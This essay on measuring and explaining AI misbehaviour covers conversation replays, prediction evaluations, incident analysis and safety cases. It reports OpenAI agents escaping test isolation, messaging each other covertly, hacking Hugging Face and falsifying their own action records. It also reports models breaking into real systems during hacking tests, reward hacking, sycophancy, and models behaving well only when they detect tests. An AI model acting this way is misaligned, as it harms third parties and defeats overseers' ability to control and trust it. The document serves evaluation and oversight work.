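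The replays gave useful but rough forecasts, 95% of which were off by a factor of 11 or less. In a narrower comparison covering GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat conversations and 1.75 with recent private ones. Replaying WildChat conversations also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the models in the original conversations had never shown this behavior.

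Outsiders usually have to grade without the model's full reasoning. Doing so raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it worsened the forecasts of concealed uncertainty much more.

WildChat conversations were poor predictors of the misbehaviour most connected with agent work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Prediction errors for these kinds of misbehaviour were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, so they could show little about what happens several hours into a task. To check the running claim, an outsider would need a public collection of agent tasks that includes files and tool results.

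Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 WildChat prompts and an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of these models already had a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates difficult conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models. This may mean that everyday lapses predict serious ones, or that Petri's overall scores also mostly reflect everyday lapses. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also warn that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but this is weak evidence against bias because the second judge may favour them too.

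Developers can also train on WildChat, as they can on any public test, which weakens it as a long-term solution. Outsiders could detect the effect of this training on the forecasts only if developers also published the real rates.

### What a replay can miss

A replay provides little information about harms too rare to show up reliably in its sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Evaluators could replay more of the conversations most likely to go wrong and correct for the uneven sample, but they would first have to know which conversations those were.

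The running claim allows a much higher rate, so sample size is less of a problem than the accuracy of the forecast. If the forecast might be too low by a factor of 1.5, it has to be below about 1 in 1,500 to support the claim. If it might be too low by a factor of 5, it has to be below 1 in 5,000. An error as large as the one for calculator hacking would require a forecast below about 1 in 21,000.

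The developer must also replay whole tasks or adjust for their length, because OpenAI judges only the model's next turn in its replays. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of overstepping at each turn, it will overstep in about 3 of every 1,000 tasks that last 30 turns.

Old conversations don't contain uses that the new model makes possible. If version 7 can control a web browser and version 6 couldn't, no customer will have asked version 6 to manage an online bank account. Even without a new product, use can change with the season or the news. The paper found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. It suggests replaying the most recent conversations available.

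Grading errors are harder to detect because the same graders produce both the forecast and the measured rate. Suppose the model misbehaves in 40 answers per 100,000, both in replay and in real use, and the graders notice half of these. The forecast and the measured rate will both be 20, so the forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high. A good match therefore shows that the replay resembled real use, but it doesn't show that the graders were right. They need a separate check, for example with answers that contain planted flaws.

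Finally, OpenAI chose the conversations, made the forecasts, ran the graders and measured the results. Registering the forecasts publicly limits what it could change unnoticed, but nobody outside the company can repeat the measurements. Forecasts may also go unchecked. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but later said it couldn't fairly compare them with the real rates because it had changed its system too much in the meantime. Without that comparison, a replay is no better evidence than any other test result. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and running them once more after release.

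### Asking people to predict

A successful replay doesn't show that the developer understands its model, since staff can run one without knowing why the model behaves as it does. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024) proposes a way to test people's understanding directly. In a prediction evaluation, people see a model's results on some tests and must forecast its results on others that they have not been able to run. Chan reasons that a developer that can't predict how its model will do on related tests probably can't predict how it will behave with customers either.

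His main example is a regulator deciding whether to permit a release. For the running claim, the developer might submit results from tasks involving passwords on a company's computers. The regulator writes 20 new tasks set in a hospital's booking system and describes them in detail to the developer's staff. The staff predict whether the model will stay within its permissions on each task, working under supervision so that they can't try the tasks on the model. The regulator then runs the model on all 20 and counts the correct predictions.

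If each prediction were a coin toss, the chance of getting at least k out of 20 correct would be the sum of C(20, i) / 2^20 for i from k to 20, where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 20 tasks. This chance is 0.058 for 14 correct predictions and 0.021 for 15, so 15 is the lowest score that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

But coin tosses are the wrong comparison if the model nearly always behaves well. Suppose it stays within its permissions in 90% of such tasks. Someone who knows nothing about the model and answers "safe" every time will usually get a high score:

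| Correct calls out of 20 | Chance by tossing a coin | Chance by always answering "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 14 or more | 0.058 | 0.998 |
| 15 or more | 0.021 | 0.989 |
| 18 or more | 0.0002 | 0.68 |

The number of correct predictions can also fail to reflect a developer's ability to tell dangerous tasks from safe ones. Suppose the model oversteps in 2 of 20 tasks. One developer answers "safe" for all of them and scores 18. Another names four tasks as dangerous, including the two in which the model oversteps, and also scores 18. Only the second developer has shown any such ability, because four tasks picked at random would include both dangerous ones only about 3% of the time. The regulator should therefore look at which failures the developer predicted, or choose tasks so that the model is likely to fail in about half.

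Twenty tasks are also too few to reliably identify a moderately good forecaster. Someone who is right 70% of the time has only a 42% chance of getting 15 or more correct. With 100 independent tasks, a forecaster needs 59 correct to rule out luck at the 5% level, and the same person would reach that score about 99% of the time.

Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. This would help with a lopsided base rate, because the control group could also guess that most tasks will go well. He also notes that calling a dangerous model safe may do more harm than calling a safe model dangerous. But if regulators penalise only the first mistake, developers will always predict danger. He proposes that regulators also judge the reasons developers give for their predictions, or penalise developers who keep overestimating the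 danger.

When new tests are scarce, a prediction evaluation gets more from each one by recording both how the model behaved and whether the developer predicted it. Like Maher's coin-caller, a developer with a record of correct and risky predictions deserves some trust about situations that nobody can test yet. Chan concedes that a regulator could instead run more tests and ignore the predictions. If the model behaves well in all of them, it may not matter that some results surprised the developer.

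### Trials with automated forecasters

OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 resemble a prediction evaluation, except that the forecasters could run the model and scored their own predictions. Other researchers have tested automated forecasters. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), a forecaster sees a model answer a question once and predicts how it will behave on related prompts, without running it again. One task is to estimate how likely the model is to give the same answer a second time.

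*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. It compared fifteen ways of predicting models' results on nine tests of conduct, including tests of flattery and of breaking rules during agent work. The answer was 0% both when the question was how often "you" would cave in and when it was how often "a capable AI assistant" would. Even when a model saw the exact test items, the correlation between its predictions and its real behaviour reached only 0.20. A forecast made without asking the model did better. A model's assurance that it would never borrow a password is therefore poor evidence for the running claim.

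*TasteVal* (2026) tested how well AI systems could predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments. It isn't about safety, but its scoring would suit a prediction evaluation. The researchers calculated the average error of two methods that required no insight: repeating the previous experiment's score, which gave 0.608, and repeating the best score so far, which gave 0.561. They also ran 24 of the experiments nine times each to measure how much the results varied by chance, and estimated that no forecaster could get the error below about 0.211. An error of 0.55 would therefore show almost no insight, while 0.25 would be close to the best possible. Evaluators need a similar lower limit for safety tests, because if a model borrows a password in half of its attempts at the same task, no forecaster can expect to be right about a single attempt more than half the time.

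## Using past incidents as evidence

A developer can also show that it understands its model by explaining the model's past failures. Suppose version 7 used a credential without permission in 12 of the 10,000 tasks in customers' logs, or 1.2 per 1,000, so the running claim is false for that version. The developer concludes that the model does this when the permitted method fails. It changes the model's training and makes the same claim for version 8.

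The explanation fits all 12 incidents, but the developer had read all 12 before proposing it. The fit is therefore weak evidence unless a false explanation would probably have failed to fit at least one of them.

### A procedure for testing an explanation

1. Write down the rival explanations before choosing one.
2. Divide the record at random. Use one part to form the explanations and leave the other part unread.
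3. Work out what each rival implies about the unread part, then read it.
4. Remove the supposed cause and run the same tasks again.
5. Try the explanation on earlier versions of the model and on other incidents.

One rival explanation for the 12 incidents is that the model uses any credential it sees, whether or not it is stuck. Another is that it loses track of what it is permitted to do after hours of work.

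The developer reads six incidents and sets six aside. It also reads some tasks in which a credential was in view and nothing went wrong, because incidents alone can't show what was unusual about them. Suppose a command had just failed in 30% of these uneventful tasks. If the model uses any credential it sees, about 30% of the incidents should also follow a failed command. If it borrows credentials when it is blocked, the share should be much higher, say 90%.

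The developer opens the other six records and finds that five of the incidents followed a failed command. The probability of exactly five is 6 × 0.9^5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.35 if the model borrows when blocked, and 6 × 0.3^5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.01 if it uses whatever it sees. This result is therefore about 35 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. That ratio depends on the 90% and the 30%, so the developer should write both down before opening the records.

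The six records may not count against the third explanation. Long tasks contain more failed commands, so a model that loses track of its permissions after several hours might also produce five out of six. To tell the two explanations apart, the developer can restart each of the 12 tasks just before the incident, 50 times unchanged and 50 times with the failed command repaired. Both sets include the same earlier hours of work, so the repair should make little difference if the model has lost track of its permissions.

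Suppose the model borrows a credential in 180 of the 600 unchanged runs and 12 of the 600 repaired ones, and that the rate falls in every one of the 12 tasks. If the repair had no effect, each task's rate would be as likely to rise as to fall, and the chance of 12 falls would be 1 in 4,096. (It would be a mistake to treat the 600 runs as independent, since they come from only 12 tasks.)

The unchanged runs are essential because if the model never borrows a credential in them, its good behaviour after the repair shows nothing. The developer should also try an irrelevant repair of about the same size, in case any change to the task would disturb the behaviour.

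A rerun like this identifies one condition the incidents depended on, but there may be others. Deleting the credentials would also have prevented all 12 incidents, as would using a model that asked for help when it got stuck.

Comparing the model with earlier versions can test a more specific explanation. If the developer blames a change it made when training version 7, version 6 should borrow credentials less often when a command fails. If version 6 does so just as often, that change was not the cause. Other incidents can show how much the explanation covers. If the model also deletes log entries in tasks where nothing has blocked it, the developer needs a second explanation for those deletions.

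### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's tests missed the problem and why the model changed, but the first explanation has much better support.

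OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and people who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the other results. This explanation could easily have been wrong, because if OpenAI had tested for sycophancy and the update had passed, the company would have needed a different account of its mistake.

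The trial was also a poor test of the cause that OpenAI later suspected. One change in the update rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and the trial's results were based partly on the same kind of rating. If people give higher ratings to a model that agrees with them, those ratings would make the model more sycophantic in training and then make it look better in the trial.

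OpenAI described its explanation for the model's change as an "early assessment". The update combined several changes, including the new reward, better use of the model's memory of each user, and fresher data. OpenAI thought each had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

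OpenAI staff emphasised different causes. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a model designer said the update had launched with a system message (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) that had unintended effects. The head of model behaviour said the company had not used people's feedback with enough nuance.

OpenAI's next steps don't settle which of them was right. On the Sunday after the release, it changed the system message, which it says was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. Even if this worked, it wouldn't show that the old message caused the behaviour, because new instructions can suppress behaviour that has another cause. The next day, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model. That removed all of the changes at once, so it is good evidence that something in the update was to blame, but it doesn't show which part.

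OpenAI could have separated the causes by testing the changes in different combinations. Three changes give eight versions, including one with none of them. If the thumbs-up reward was enough by itself, all four versions that include it should be sycophantic. If the problem came from the combination, versions with only one change should be close to normal. OpenAI says it usually tests changes separately before combining them, so it may already have had some of these versions and needed only to test them for sycophancy. Its post doesn't report any such comparison. The explanation is plausible, because ratings can favour agreeable answers, but a developer should not treat it as established.

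### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face left a much larger record. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with its usual safeguards turned off. Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others and from the internet, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 used it. They also got onto the internet, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

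Fortune's (2026) early explanation, in late July, was that the agents had been looking for answers to help them pass the test and might not have thought of this as cheating. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI agreed that the agents were looking for solutions, but called this cheating. It blamed the combination of impossible tasks in the test, the models' persistence, and messages from other agents.

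On the same day, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a joint account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They conclude that most agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Some of these explanations could be true at the same time. An impossible task could have prompted an agent to cheat, the agent's training could have made it willing to, and its immediate aim could have been to learn about the scorer. The table lists what each explanation implies.

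| Explanation | What it implies | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| The agents didn't realise they had left the test | They would describe Hugging Face as part of the exercise | Agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope, and Wijk and colleagues saw none conclude that it was intended |
| They wanted the answers | They would lose interest once they had them | They had worked out how to produce the answers about two days before the break-in |
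| They wanted to learn about the scorer | They would look for its code and lose interest if it wasn't there | Nearly all the agents examined mentioned the scorer, and one leading agent lost interest after finding no link to the test |
| Impossible tasks drove them to cheat | Agents with such tasks would be the most involved | 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved |
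| Training had rewarded cheating | Cheating would increase during training | OpenAI found such an increase in its own records |

The second row is the best evidence against the view that the agents mainly wanted answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a general way to produce the correct answer to any task. But they mistakenly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. Some agents might still have been searching for answers because they wanted a worked solution to copy.

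The classification of motives is weaker evidence. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack, examine 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work, so most had both motives. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues often found the two motives hard to tell apart, and they had no time to check the model's judgements in detail.

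What OpenAI should fix depends on which explanation is right. If the agents were trying to find answers, OpenAI could remove much of the incentive by keeping solutions off the internet. That would do little if they were trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI could check by running a sealed copy of the test, giving some agents the scorer's code and others a set of solutions. If Wijk and colleagues are right, providing the code should reduce the attacks more than providing the solutions.

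There is stronger support for the role of impossible tasks. Only 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely as a solved one to come up there. OpenAI had a good reason to look at this, since the makers of the test had already said that some tasks might be impossible. It also identified the unsolved tasks from models' scores, not from what agents said on the board. Most agents that were on the board during the attack joined in quickly, so whatever led them to the board matters a great deal.

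However, agents also work longer on tasks they can't solve, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. Time may therefore explain part of the difference. A rerun could separate the effect of time from the effect of impossibility by giving some agents impossible tasks with little time and others solvable tasks with a lot of time.

OpenAI had already run an unplanned repeat of the experiment. In early July it discovered that agents had taken over an internal server that supplied their software. It blocked the route they had used, withdrew a shared login and replaced the server with an empty one, which erased the old messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages and were back on the internet. The old security flaw and the old messages were therefore not necessary for the behaviour. But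 OpenAI had trained some of these agents while an earlier message board existed, so they might have learned the idea then.

OpenAI also found earlier incidents unrelated to hacking tests. In May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but couldn't open them because it had no internet access. It tried to break out through the same server. These cases suggest that blocked tasks can lead to break-out attempts outside hacking tests too. To find out how much more often agents try to break out when a task is blocked, OpenAI would also need to count attempts in tasks that agents could complete normally.

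The evidence about training comes only from OpenAI, because training was outside the scope of the joint investigation. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and received a reward for it. A review of the models' written reasoning showed that such cheating became more common as training went on. The explanation implies this increase, but the models might also have cheated more because they became better at finding weaknesses.

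OpenAI then reran the test with the instructions and supporting software that its customers get, and found that attacks on outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is useful evidence that customers were at much lower risk than the incident alone would suggest. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and because it changed the instructions and the software together, the results don't show which of these made the difference. They also don't show why the agents attacked at all.

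The joint investigation shows why it is worth setting part of a record aside. Wijk and colleagues began with about 80 transcripts and then had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A simpler search, for any agent that had used the message board, brought the total to about 1,300. The larger set changed their account substantially, and they learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. If they had first written down what each explanation implied, they could have used the thousand or so new transcripts as a test. They had only six days at OpenAI and an incomplete record, so they understandably prioritized finding out what had happened.

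### When "the evaluation was misconfigured" is a finding

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the break-ins in six of them. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but because of a mistake in the set-up they could reach the real internet. Forkast quotes Anthropic's description of this as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.)

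This explanation combines a claim about the test environment with a claim about the model. The first is a finding that can be established without assuming that the model is well behaved. Network settings and logs can show whether a connection was open, and they might have shown that it was closed and that the model had broken through, as OpenAI's agents did. Similarly, the astronomers in 1919 could show that a mirror was distorted without assuming that Einstein was right.

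The claim is that the model acted as it did mainly because of the mistake. This implies that the same model would hold back if nobody had misinformed it, or if it noticed that the systems were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case that tests the first implication. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In replays of that incident, Mythos 5 continued its attack even when its notes described the target as a real person, which makes it even harder to blame a faulty set-up.

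Similarly, TechFeed reports that Opus 4.7, one of the models in the July disclosure, apparently carried on after concluding that it had probably reached a real company's systems. If this is right, the false instructions can't fully explain what it did.

Anthropic later searched more widely and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the same outside partner built the test environments in all four cases. This supports the claim about the environment, because a partner that made the mistake once might well have made it before. But it also means four different models acted badly when they had the chance, which is harder to explain as a quirk of one model.

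Anthropic deserves credit for searching so many runs, publishing incidents that nobody else had reported and revising its explanation. By September, it was blaming a "failure of operational security" while conceding that its models are not "perfectly aligned", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned*. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

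Those transcripts could provide a comparison that the original figures lack. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but a model could break into a real system only in runs where it could reach one. If there were 600 such runs, the rate would be 1 in 100. An investigator would need to find the runs in which a model had the same opportunity and count how often it stopped.

"The evaluation was misconfigured" is a finding if:

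- somebody had recorded the intended settings before the test;
- logs that the model couldn't alter show that the real settings were different;
- the same model holds back when the settings are correct and it has a similar temptation.

Blaming an incident on misconfiguration becomes an excuse if a company applies that term to any opening a model exploits. Every unauthorised action needs an opening, so this explanation would fit every incident, including one in which the model acted deliberately.

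Even a well-supported finding of misconfiguration may not help the running claim. Customers also leave passwords in shared folders and give software more access than it needs, and the claim covers what the model does in those conditions.

### Altering the mechanism

Repairing a command or closing a network connection changes the model's surroundings. If the proposed cause is inside the model, researchers can change that instead and leave the task as it was. Suppose a developer thinks its model borrows credentials because it believes the task is only a test. Researchers look for a pattern in the model's activations that accompanies this belief, then replay the incidents while changing the pattern's strength. If the explanation is right, the model should borrow credentials less often when they weaken the pattern and more often when they strengthen it, and random changes of the same size should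 have little effect.

Suppose the model borrows a credential in 30% of the unaltered replays, 12% when the pattern is weakened and 45% when it is strengthened, and that random changes leave the rate at about 30%. Changes that merely damaged the model would probably not lower the rate in one case and raise it in the other. A correlation between the pattern and the borrowing would be much weaker evidence that the pattern causes the borrowing, because both might depend on the wording of the tasks.

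An experiment like this shows that a pattern can influence behaviour, which is not enough to explain a particular incident. The researchers would also have to show that the pattern was active just before the incident and less active in similar tasks that went well. They should keep their changes within the range that occurs naturally, because a large enough change can make a model do things it would never otherwise do. The size of the effect also matters. A fall from 30% to 12% would remove more than half of the borrowing, but a fall to only 27% would leave most of it unexplained.

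Researchers can also alter the training that supposedly produced the mechanism. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how behaviour changes. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could train a model without the tasks that had rewarded cheating, check that it was about as capable as the original, and run both through the same test. If both models attacked equally often, those tasks were probably not the cause. Retraining a large model is expensive, but a smaller model or a later stage of training might be enough for a first test.

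None of this is possible if the model is no longer available. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. Wijk and colleagues could study what this model had written, but they couldn't run it to see whether changing one thing would make it act differently. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either. After a serious incident, a developer should therefore preserve the exact version of the model involved, along with its instructions and tools.

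### From a cause to a failure rate

A well-tested explanation of past failures supports a claim about what caused them, but only indirectly supports the claim that failures will be rare. Suppose the developer has shown that failed commands led to 10 of version 7's 12 incidents, and that its new training prevents 95% of such incidents. It can then expect 0.5 incidents of this kind in the next 10,000 tasks, plus 2 from other causes. The total of 2.5 is well below the limit of 1 in 1,000, which would allow 10.

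This forecast also assumes that version 8 has no new faults, and version 7's incidents provide no evidence about that. GPT-5.1's habit of using its browser as a calculator, for example, was a new kind of misbehaviour that past incidents would not have revealed. If a new fault in version 8 leads to unauthorised actions in 8 of every 10,000 tasks, the total is 10.5 per 10,000 and the claim is false, even though the developer explained the old incidents correctly and fixed their cause.

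The record also contains only the incidents that somebody noticed. If the developer's method detects half of all unauthorised actions, version 7 had about 24. The roughly 12 that the method missed may have a different cause, especially if they were harder to notice because the model had hidden them.

More incidents make it easier to test an explanation, but they also suggest a higher incident rate. A developer with 100 incidents can set 50 aside for testing and compare several possible causes. A developer with no incidents can't do this, but may still have the safer model.

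The explanation can still help the developer choose its next tests. The developer can write new tasks in which a permitted route fails, in settings unlike those of the original incidents, and see whether the repair still works. It can also register the forecast of 2.5 incidents in 10,000 tasks before it releases version 8. If customers' logs then contain 9 incidents, the running claim may still be true, but the developer has probably misunderstood the cause, overestimated its repair or missed a new fault.

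## Weighing the evidence and reporting confidence

When a developer wants to release version 8 of its model, its evidence for the running claim may include a clean test, a replay of customers' tasks and an audit for hidden behaviour, as well as the forecast from past incidents. All of these are imperfect, and their combined value depends largely on whether they would miss the same failures.

### When two tests share a blind spot

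Suppose two tests each have a 0.22 chance of missing a model that breaks the claim. This figure is the chance of a clean run of 3,000 tasks when graders notice half of all unauthorised actions. If the tests are independent, the chance that both miss the model is 0.22 × 0.22, or about 0.05.

Now suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the model's failures are of a kind neither test can detect, such as actions in a browser session that the task log doesn't cover. If each test still misses 0.22 of the time overall, its chance of a miss when there is no blind spot must be about 0.13, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.13 ≈ 0.22. The chance that both miss is then

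0.1 + 0.9 × 0.13² ≈ 0.12.

A third test with the same blind spot would lower the chance that all the tests miss only to about 10%, whereas three independent tests would all miss about 1% of the time. Longer tests don't help either, because the joint chance of a miss can't fall below 10% while the blind spot remains.

Using the same grader is a common cause of shared blind spots. If one model grades both the written test and the replay but never flags deleted log entries, the new model can pass both while deleting log entries in each.

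Tests can also share a source, and two sets of tasks based on the same published incident reports will both omit whatever those reports left out. Tasks from different sources may still share a weakness, as OpenAI concedes about its own methods. It uses fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI auditors that repeatedly alter a task to provoke misbehaviour. Replaying real conversations makes a test harder to recognise, but inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses can still show that it is a test. A model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a simulation could pass both a fixed test and a replay. Monitoring real use avoids this weakness, although it may rely on the same graders.

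Even outside assessors find it harder to avoid depending on the same developer. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, will work from OpenAI's training records, test results and monitoring data. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

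An evaluator can measure some of this dependence by planting flaws. Suppose she plants 50, and each of two methods misses 11. If the methods were independent, she would expect both to miss the same two or three. If both miss the same six, chance is a poor explanation (the probability of six or more is below 1%), and she should put the joint miss rate at 12%. This test reveals blind spots only for the kinds of flaws she thought to plant. Replacing whatever the tests share is often a better use of effort than running more tasks. For the running claim, she could give the second test a different grader and keep network records that the model can't access.

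### The safety case

Developers increasingly use safety cases to try to explain why their results support a claim, which a list of results doesn't do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to do so.

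A safety case for the running claim might rest on a clean test and four further steps: the tasks resembled customers' work, the graders noticed at least half of all unauthorised actions, the log covered every route the model could take, and the model behaves the same way when it suspects a test. All four steps must hold for the argument to work. If each is 90% likely to hold and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9^4, or about 66%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Dependence can strengthen the argument when the steps tend to hold or fail together, because there are then fewer separate ways for it to fail.

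Apollo's assessment is organised similarly. Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not encourage them to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that the models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The second and third claims rely on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving any sign in its reasoning, internal records that show no attempts are weaker evidence that it has never tried.

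In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers defend such assumptions to outside experts and publish them, except for details that would give malicious people ideas. They argue that if a developer can't justify an assumption, nobody should infer anything about the model's abilities beyond the specific tests. They would still run the tests, because the results can be useful, but they would not let a developer cite the results as proof of safety. For high-risk systems, they want development to stop unless reviewers judge the assumptions very likely to be true.

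### How objections enter the record

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write such arguments before they train a model, as well as before they release it. The proposal would require structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

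A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would handle objections to the safety case for a training run. Once the training team has written the case, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. If somebody later finds a security flaw or anything else that might undermine the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

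For the running claim, an evaluator could keep a record of objections to each step. One entry might challenge the step "graders notice at least half of unauthorised actions" on the grounds that planted actions are easier to notice than natural ones. The developer replies that it planted actions in three ways and used the lowest detection rate. The objector accepts that this helps but points out that all three involved credential theft, so the entry stays open. Readers can then see where the argument is weak without rediscovering the objection themselves.

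OpenAI's guidelines also propose a limit on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. The developer would block further progress if a model exceeded that limit. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. By November, however, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that models needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release.

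### Criticism of safety cases

Safety cases usually list risks and answer each one, but critics doubt that anyone can write a complete list. This is one of the main worries about OpenAI's guidelines in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Mowshowitz thinks following the guidelines fully would greatly improve on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Dissent reports partly address the problem of incomplete lists, since a second person may think of a risk the first one missed. But a colleague who has read the same documents and had the same training is likely to miss many of the same risks.

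Others have argued that the evidence is too weak to support the argument that rests on it. Developers once relied mainly on the argument that their models couldn't do serious harm. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that researchers expected this argument to fail as models improved. Lawrence Chan, then at METR, said developers would have to argue instead that a model can't do dangerous things while people are watching it closely. He added that tests of such safeguards were still rudimentary. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute had written in August 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time.

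Anthropic has since tried to write a safety case about the risk that a model itself acts against people's intentions. In his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman says the company had to abandon one form of argument it had planned to use because it proved unworkable. Outside reviewers disagreed with some details of the finished report but accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low. Their agreement is better evidence than the company's own opinion, but weaker than several independent investigations would be, because the reviewers were judging an argument that Anthropic had written.

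The vetoes in OpenAI's procedure have a similar weakness, because every leader who holds one works for the company that wants to train the model. Mowshowitz would ideally also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. Robust vetoes matter most when stopping is expensive, because leaders are then under pressure to accept a safety case they doubt.

### Words for the verdict

Readers who can't follow every calculation need a short verdict that means the same thing each time. An evaluator could use these four:

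| Verdict | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Survived a test likely to expose the failure | A model that only just broke the claim would have failed at least 80% of the time. The evaluator has measured what the method misses and allowed for leaks, tuning and recognition. |
| Supported if a named assumption holds | The evidence would earn the first verdict if something were true that nobody has established. The verdict states what it is. |
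| Consistent with the evidence but hardly tested | Nothing contradicts the claim, but a model that broke it would probably have passed too, or nobody knows how often it would have. |
| Not tested | None of the evidence could have revealed this kind of failure. |

The 80% threshold is a convention, and an evaluator should demand more when the possible harm is greater. She should always state the figure beside the verdict. If a test would have exposed a false claim between 50% and 80% of the time, the figure alone is clearer than any of these phrases. Results that differ greatly from what the claim implies contradict it, and she should say so.

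Each piece of evidence and each untested kind of failure needs its own verdict, because a single verdict on the whole claim can hide a serious gap. For example, ten clean tests of password handling don't make up for having no information about what the model does in a browser.

### The running claim as a one-page report

Here is how an evaluator might report on version 8 before its release. The figures are invented.

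The claim is that in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks from customers' own work, version 8 uses a credential, file, account or network address that neither the customer nor its administrator has permitted. The claim applies to version 8 with the tools and permissions that business customers will have at release.

| Evidence | What it could have caught | How it was compromised | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
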